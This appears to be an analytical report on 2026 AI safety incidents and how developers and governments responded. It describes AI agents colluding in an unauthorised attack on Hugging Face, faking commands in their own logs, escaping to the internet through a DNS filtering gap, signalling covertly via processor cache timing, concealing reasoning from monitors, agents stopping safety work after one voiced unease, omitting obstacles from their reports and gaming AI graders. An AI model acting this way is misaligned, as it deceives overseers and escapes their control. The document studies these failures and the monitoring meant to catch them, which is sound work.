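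The second surprise was that agents acted together. Anthropic's argument in February that Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own safety assessment included a section on "limited opportunity for collusion". OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. The agents assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also faked some of the commands in their own records. METR had found no effective tampering of this kind in any of the incidents it catalogued. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

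The information already existed, but each developer searched its records only after someone had been attacked. OpenAI later found in its training records that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model. ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. Anthropic already held the logs that revealed its breaches.

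"Delayed detection" is a slightly misleading name for the third problem, because people or tools at OpenAI noticed something in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

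METR's experiment at Anthropic had tested whether a hostile agent could get past the monitors. At OpenAI, the staff response to alerts was weaker than the monitoring itself. As a hypothetical example, if monitors flag 95% of escapes and staff stop one in three flagged runs, about 32% of escapes end early. Perfect monitors would raise this to only 33%, while stopping two in three flagged runs would raise it to 63%.

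### Whether anyone gave a usable probability

METR judged that small rogue deployments were "plausibly" within reach, and Anthropic rated its risks "very low" or "low". Neither expressed its main conclusion as a number. To decide whether to take a precaution, a manager needs to know at least roughly whether

chance of harm > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

If stopping a test for a week costs $1 million and a break-in would cost $20 million, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that week is above 5%. A reader could take "plausibly" to mean 2% or 40%, which lead to opposite decisions.

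We could also have learned more from the outcome if the reports had given probabilities. If one forecaster had put the chance of such an attack by the end of July at 20% and another at 2%, the attack would have favoured the first forecast by ten to one. A forecast of "plausible" can't be scored this way because it is compatible with either outcome.

METR could reasonably answer that it had no record of similar events from which to calculate a probability, and that a made-up figure would have looked more precise than it was. Its conclusion was still more useful than a single rating, because METR distinguished what agents could do from what they could not and predicted the direction and rough speed of change. A developer could have acted on this in May by checking its test environments.

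Anthropic's ratings concern catastrophes, so July did not prove them wrong. But without numbers it is hard to say what would.

### What an outsider can check

METR was unusually open about the limits of its report. It did not need the companies' approval to publish, which it considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could silently leave the exercise before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted this explicitly only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with developers, and one reader commented under the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR wrote that this dependence affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgements. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim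 that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Companies that withdraw silently can bias the published result even if everything in it is true. Suppose eight companies take part, METR finds serious problems at four, and two of those four withdraw. The published report then shows serious problems at two of six companies, or one in three, when the real rate is one in two.

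These limits weaken METR's reassuring conclusion, that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust, more than its alarming one. The reassuring conclusion depends more on METR having seen everything important. Companies have little reason to remove evidence that makes them look safe, so the evidence of danger that remained is likely to be sound.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had narrower access. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later attack on its own systems. It could also redact private information, and it limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. They examined how the agents behaved, but did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or whether its planned fixes would work. According to its technical report,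 OpenAI separately engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their choices.

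More access improved the findings. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage of some large project. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

The two accounts of the attack also differ. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would not have stopped agents that already had the answers. OpenAI also writes that no tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two statements may refer to different records, but readers can't tell. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's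 report when they finished their own.

According to The Decoder, METR would want a full investigation to find out, among other things, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

Outsiders have even less evidence about Anthropic's breaches. Hugging Face could confirm much of what happened to it, but the organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and was discussing an outside review with METR. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

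### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low" and made the change mainly because it had become less certain. Neither rating has a number, so outsiders cannot tell how much the estimated risk rose.

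A developer's earlier risk rating can be hard to establish. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but the rating in the February report as first published was "very low". METR (2026) wrote in May that it expected Anthropic to update the public version, so the rating may have changed between the two reports. Anyone tracking a developer's judgements over time needs the earlier versions of its reports as well as the current one.

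The August report's account of failures in Anthropic's safety processes is more informative than the ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers the largest failure. A setting meant for internal testing switched off the bioweapon filter in a system used by contractors, along with the records that would have shown what the filter missed. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and, according to the blog post, involved about 50,000 people. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping to make known biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". The filter had been off for about nine months by then, and the assessment had not included this system. Anthropic later used a model to search the stored conversations. People checked 62 that the model had flagged and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical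 help.

In another case, several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. One wrote in it that it was uneasy about the task and had decided to stop looking for new methods. Other agents read the note and did the same. The automated scores continued to look normal, and nobody noticed for three days. The experiment was small and the agents hid nothing, but it is a second example of agents influencing one another through a shared file while the people in charge were monitoring something else.

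A third failure affects METR's conclusion that monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work. METR based this partly on the companies' statements that they did not intentionally train the reasoning to look legible, but those statements did not rule out accidental training. According to the blog post, Anthropic's scoring systems had repeatedly seen models' private reasoning by mistake, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. In the affected training, the systems saw the reasoning in 5.1% of cases for Mythos Preview and in 0.2% to 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at concealing forbidden behaviour in tests where a monitor could read its reasoning.

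Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the disclosures moderately reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He said this depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst, an assumption that readers of a voluntary report have to make.

METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, and wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Readers would notice if a company quietly withdrew from the second round, because they know which four took part in the first, but they would not learn why it withdrew.

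## How developers and governments have acted on the evidence

Developers' conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether safety tests and published reports mainly create false confidence. If they do, developers should have kept going unless something forced them to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least ten restrictions on their own work between July and November, and some followed a test result rather than an attack. But OpenAI also released models with problems it had not solved, and Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause before the year's serious incidents began.

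| When | Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Competition | No end date |
| By 20 July | OpenAI withdraws a long-running model from its staff | Failures in internal use | Until new safeguards allowed limited access |
| July | OpenAI stops research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Lifted case by case |
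| 7 August | OpenAI restricts work on GPT-6 Astra | Tests of hacking ability | Until each task met stricter security rules |
| By 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI holds back its largest training run of this kind | Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic halts outside hacking evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks |
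| By September | OpenAI removes live internet access from the training of its leading models | Hugging Face attack | Until safeguards improve |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | GPT-6.2 Astra followed after 50 days |
| 17 November | OpenAI tightens limits on hacking help for GPT-6.2 | Tests before release | No end date |

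Five of the ten restrictions followed incidents or failures in use, three followed tests, and two followed both. These totals depend on how the decisions are divided, and the types of restriction are more informative. Incidents mostly led to halts in research and training, while OpenAI used test results to decide which models to release and on what terms. The table contains only decisions that became public, so it can't show how often a worrying test result led to no action.

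### When OpenAI could not rule out its highest risk level

Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold for cybersecurity. It was acting on that uncertainty and had not yet shown that Astra was that dangerous.

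OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the score was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the same flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

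OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, under the restrictions, the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It had previously required this only for training and evaluations. Many tasks involving Astra stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. Its acceptance of these delays and costs suggests that it did not want its tests only as a justification for continuing.

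OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with restrictions on its help with hacking. The rating led to more protection and a short delay, which is all OpenAI had committed to in its framework.

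### Two pauses in training

OpenAI said it paused some training in August because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued.

During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring and set a rule for serious alerts. If staff could not conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity. An incident on 20 September tested this rule. While trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a model in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to consult an outside chatbot.

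The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, but Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person began to review the alert. As in July, the response was weaker than the monitoring. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and the people responding were confused when it didn't. If the rule covered this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

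OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese outlet IThome. That removes most of the delay between the order and the stop, but it can't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order.

OpenAI spent part of the 11-day pause trying to break out of its own research systems, giving teams of agents its source code and some hints and telling them to look for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines, which are meant to separate a program from the computer it runs on. They also found a way to signal to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI says none of them found a route to the internet that was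 easy to exploit without the monitors noticing. Because the agents had source code and hints, this is better evidence than an ordinary passed test, though OpenAI admits that future models may find other gaps.

By then, OpenAI had already replaced the live internet in training with a stored copy of the web. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler had doubted whether the benefits of such isolation outweighed the drawbacks for a company acting alone. He thought complete separation would mean moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI chose a less drastic policy that lets its systems keep the connections they need to operate. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, so OpenAI was not acting entirely alone.

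OpenAI restarted its largest training run 23 days before the September escape. It evidently thought its August repairs were good enough, but they left a gap that a model found. Someone who holds the step-by-step view can fairly answer that the harm was slight, the monitors worked and the next repairs were better. But each of these depends on people being able to stop the model after it gets out.

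### The model OpenAI held back and its successor

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the strongest evidence that tests can hold back a release as well as justify one. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

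This decision delayed a product, and no outside victim had forced it. Outside pressure may still have contributed. OpenAI had paused training the week before, after incidents that included unauthorised access to government websites. Technology executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the decision.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on browser flaws disclosed between June and August, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The testing company Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though it failed all 15 of the hardest challenges. OpenAI responded by making the new models refuse more high-risk requests by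 default. It accepted that this would obstruct some legitimate research and make them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

The new models had other unsolved problems. They more often omitted obstacles from reports on their work, and OpenAI was still investigating why at release. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The two scored about the same on most alignment evaluations, which Zvi interprets as a regression because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

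His reading is right only if recognising a test makes the model behave better, and nobody has published the figures needed to correct GPT-6.2 Astra's scores for that effect.

Early evidence since the release is mixed. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs across 25 ordinary scenarios, far less often than the recent Google models it tested. But Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of users' reactions, describes a model that often goes beyond what the user asked for and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward. Users' complaints can't establish how often this happens, but they describe a fault that a test scored by an AI grader could easily miss.

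Holding back a release also does little about dangers inside the company. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Passed tests that misled

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July. The company had let some staff use a model trained to work on its own for long periods, and they saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. It concluded that releasing models in stages is valuable. The case supports that conclusion for failures mild enough to survive, but it shows that the earlier evaluation results were poor assurance of the model's safety.

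In a second case, OpenAI built a test after the Hugging Face attack to see whether models stay within their assigned task when it is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cited this result in its release announcement as one reason users could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

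On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute published the simulated hacking results, in which Astra attacked outside targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Financial Express put Astra's rate at 29.2% of runs. The results of the two tests therefore differ even on which model is better at staying in scope.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If Astra had a 29.2% chance of leaving its scope in each independent run, the probability of 20 clean runs in a row would be

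0.708²⁰ ≈ 0.001

Unless OpenAI used very few runs, the tests must have measured behavior in different situations. OpenAI's score may have been accurate for its own test, but it was misleading as evidence that Astra would respect limits in general.

This is the best evidence in the 2026 record of false confidence, but it is incomplete. OpenAI used the score to encourage trust in its product, but it has not said how much the score influenced its decision to release the model. It had also run many other tests.

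Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, says in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) that the evaluations developers publish may not represent the conditions in which they actually use their models. He also thinks that switching off safeguards inside the companies may have contributed to some recent incidents, but he does not identify a specific incident.

### A weaker pledge and worried staff

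In 2025, METR found that developers' safety policies commonly included a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appeared before protections were ready. Anthropic weakened its commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that a pause by one cautious developer may let a less cautious one move ahead. But the change also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when a developer is most tempted to take risks. Anthropic still stopped some work in August without the old pledge. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company told Axios in November that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Anthropic was free to make these choices case by case, so outsiders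 have less basis than before for predicting what would make it stop.

Many people inside the companies do not seem reassured. On 24 November, Axios reported that more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic had described unreleased models that had become very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in testing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or made up explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

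Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the company or offer them only for specialised work. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety, and Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) reports that some sources considered executives out of touch with the size of the risk.

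OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. In their replies, neither company disputed the description of the models. Anthropic's point is a good objection to keeping dangerous models in-house, but it applies equally to Anthropic's own decisions to hold back releases.

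The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to a journalist about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues, so we can't infer from the report what most staff believe. It does suggest that confidence varies within a company. Someone who sees the raw results may be alarmed while someone who reads only the summary is not. Senior staff can be worried too. Two days before the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

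The warnings did not lead to a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 a week earlier, and on 23 November it began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation. Neither company announced that it would stop training or releasing new models.

### What governments did

American officials reacted to the incidents quickly, but mostly without new laws. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside systems, including some US government websites. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. Axios reported that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach probably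 did not prompt it.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed. In July, however, OpenAI's staff had several alerts and did not understand their importance, and an auditor who arrives months after such a failure can explain it but can't stop it while it is happening.

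Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If a developer is then releasing models at the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra releases, which came 75 days apart, it will release almost five between audits. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking a company's procedures, such as who can stop a training run and how quickly, than the safety of any one model.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. These powers took effect on a timetable that lawmakers set in 2024, not in response to the incidents. They matter most when a company would prefer to go ahead with a release, but there is no public example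 from 2026 of the Commission using them to stop one.

Laws have had some effect on what companies write down. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's code. But the company says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and goes beyond current legal requirements. When OpenAI explains its pauses, it also cites incidents and test results, not legal duties.

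Business Standard noted that developers still controlled much of the safety testing in November, even though they had called for independent assessment. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees who had raised concerns. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year.

Restraint by the leading companies, such as pausing the training of Astra, also does not stop criminals from using open models they have already downloaded. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in late November that AI-aided attacks had risen markedly since September, helped by cheap open models.

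### What would have happened otherwise

Because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe what it would have done after release. The decision would look too cautious if the model would have caused no harm, and essential if it would have attacked another company. OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty by publishing results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, which would at least show whether the fault that stopped the first model's release is smaller in the second.

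The commercial cost is easier to estimate. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have received a new Astra 17 to 47 days earlier. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, though they covered different kinds of work and staff used the time to strengthen security. These commercial costs are real, but they are small compared with the cost of waiting for evidence that a developer's measures would hold against a much more capable system.

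It is also hard to separate the influence of tests from that of incidents. In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop a hacking test after an alert about an internal server. Three months later, the company held back a finished model because of internal tests. Staff may have taken warnings more seriously after the July attack, in which case the September tests influenced the decision partly because of that incident. But the models had also become more capable, and senior staff pay more attention to a release decision than to a server alert, which could also explain the different response.

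A developer could make its next decision easier to judge by writing down, before it sees any results, which result would lead it to stop, for how long, and what evidence would let it resume. OpenAI did part of this in its rule for Critical capabilities, and it can be held to that rule. In its announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company referred to a standard without specifying it, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same one.
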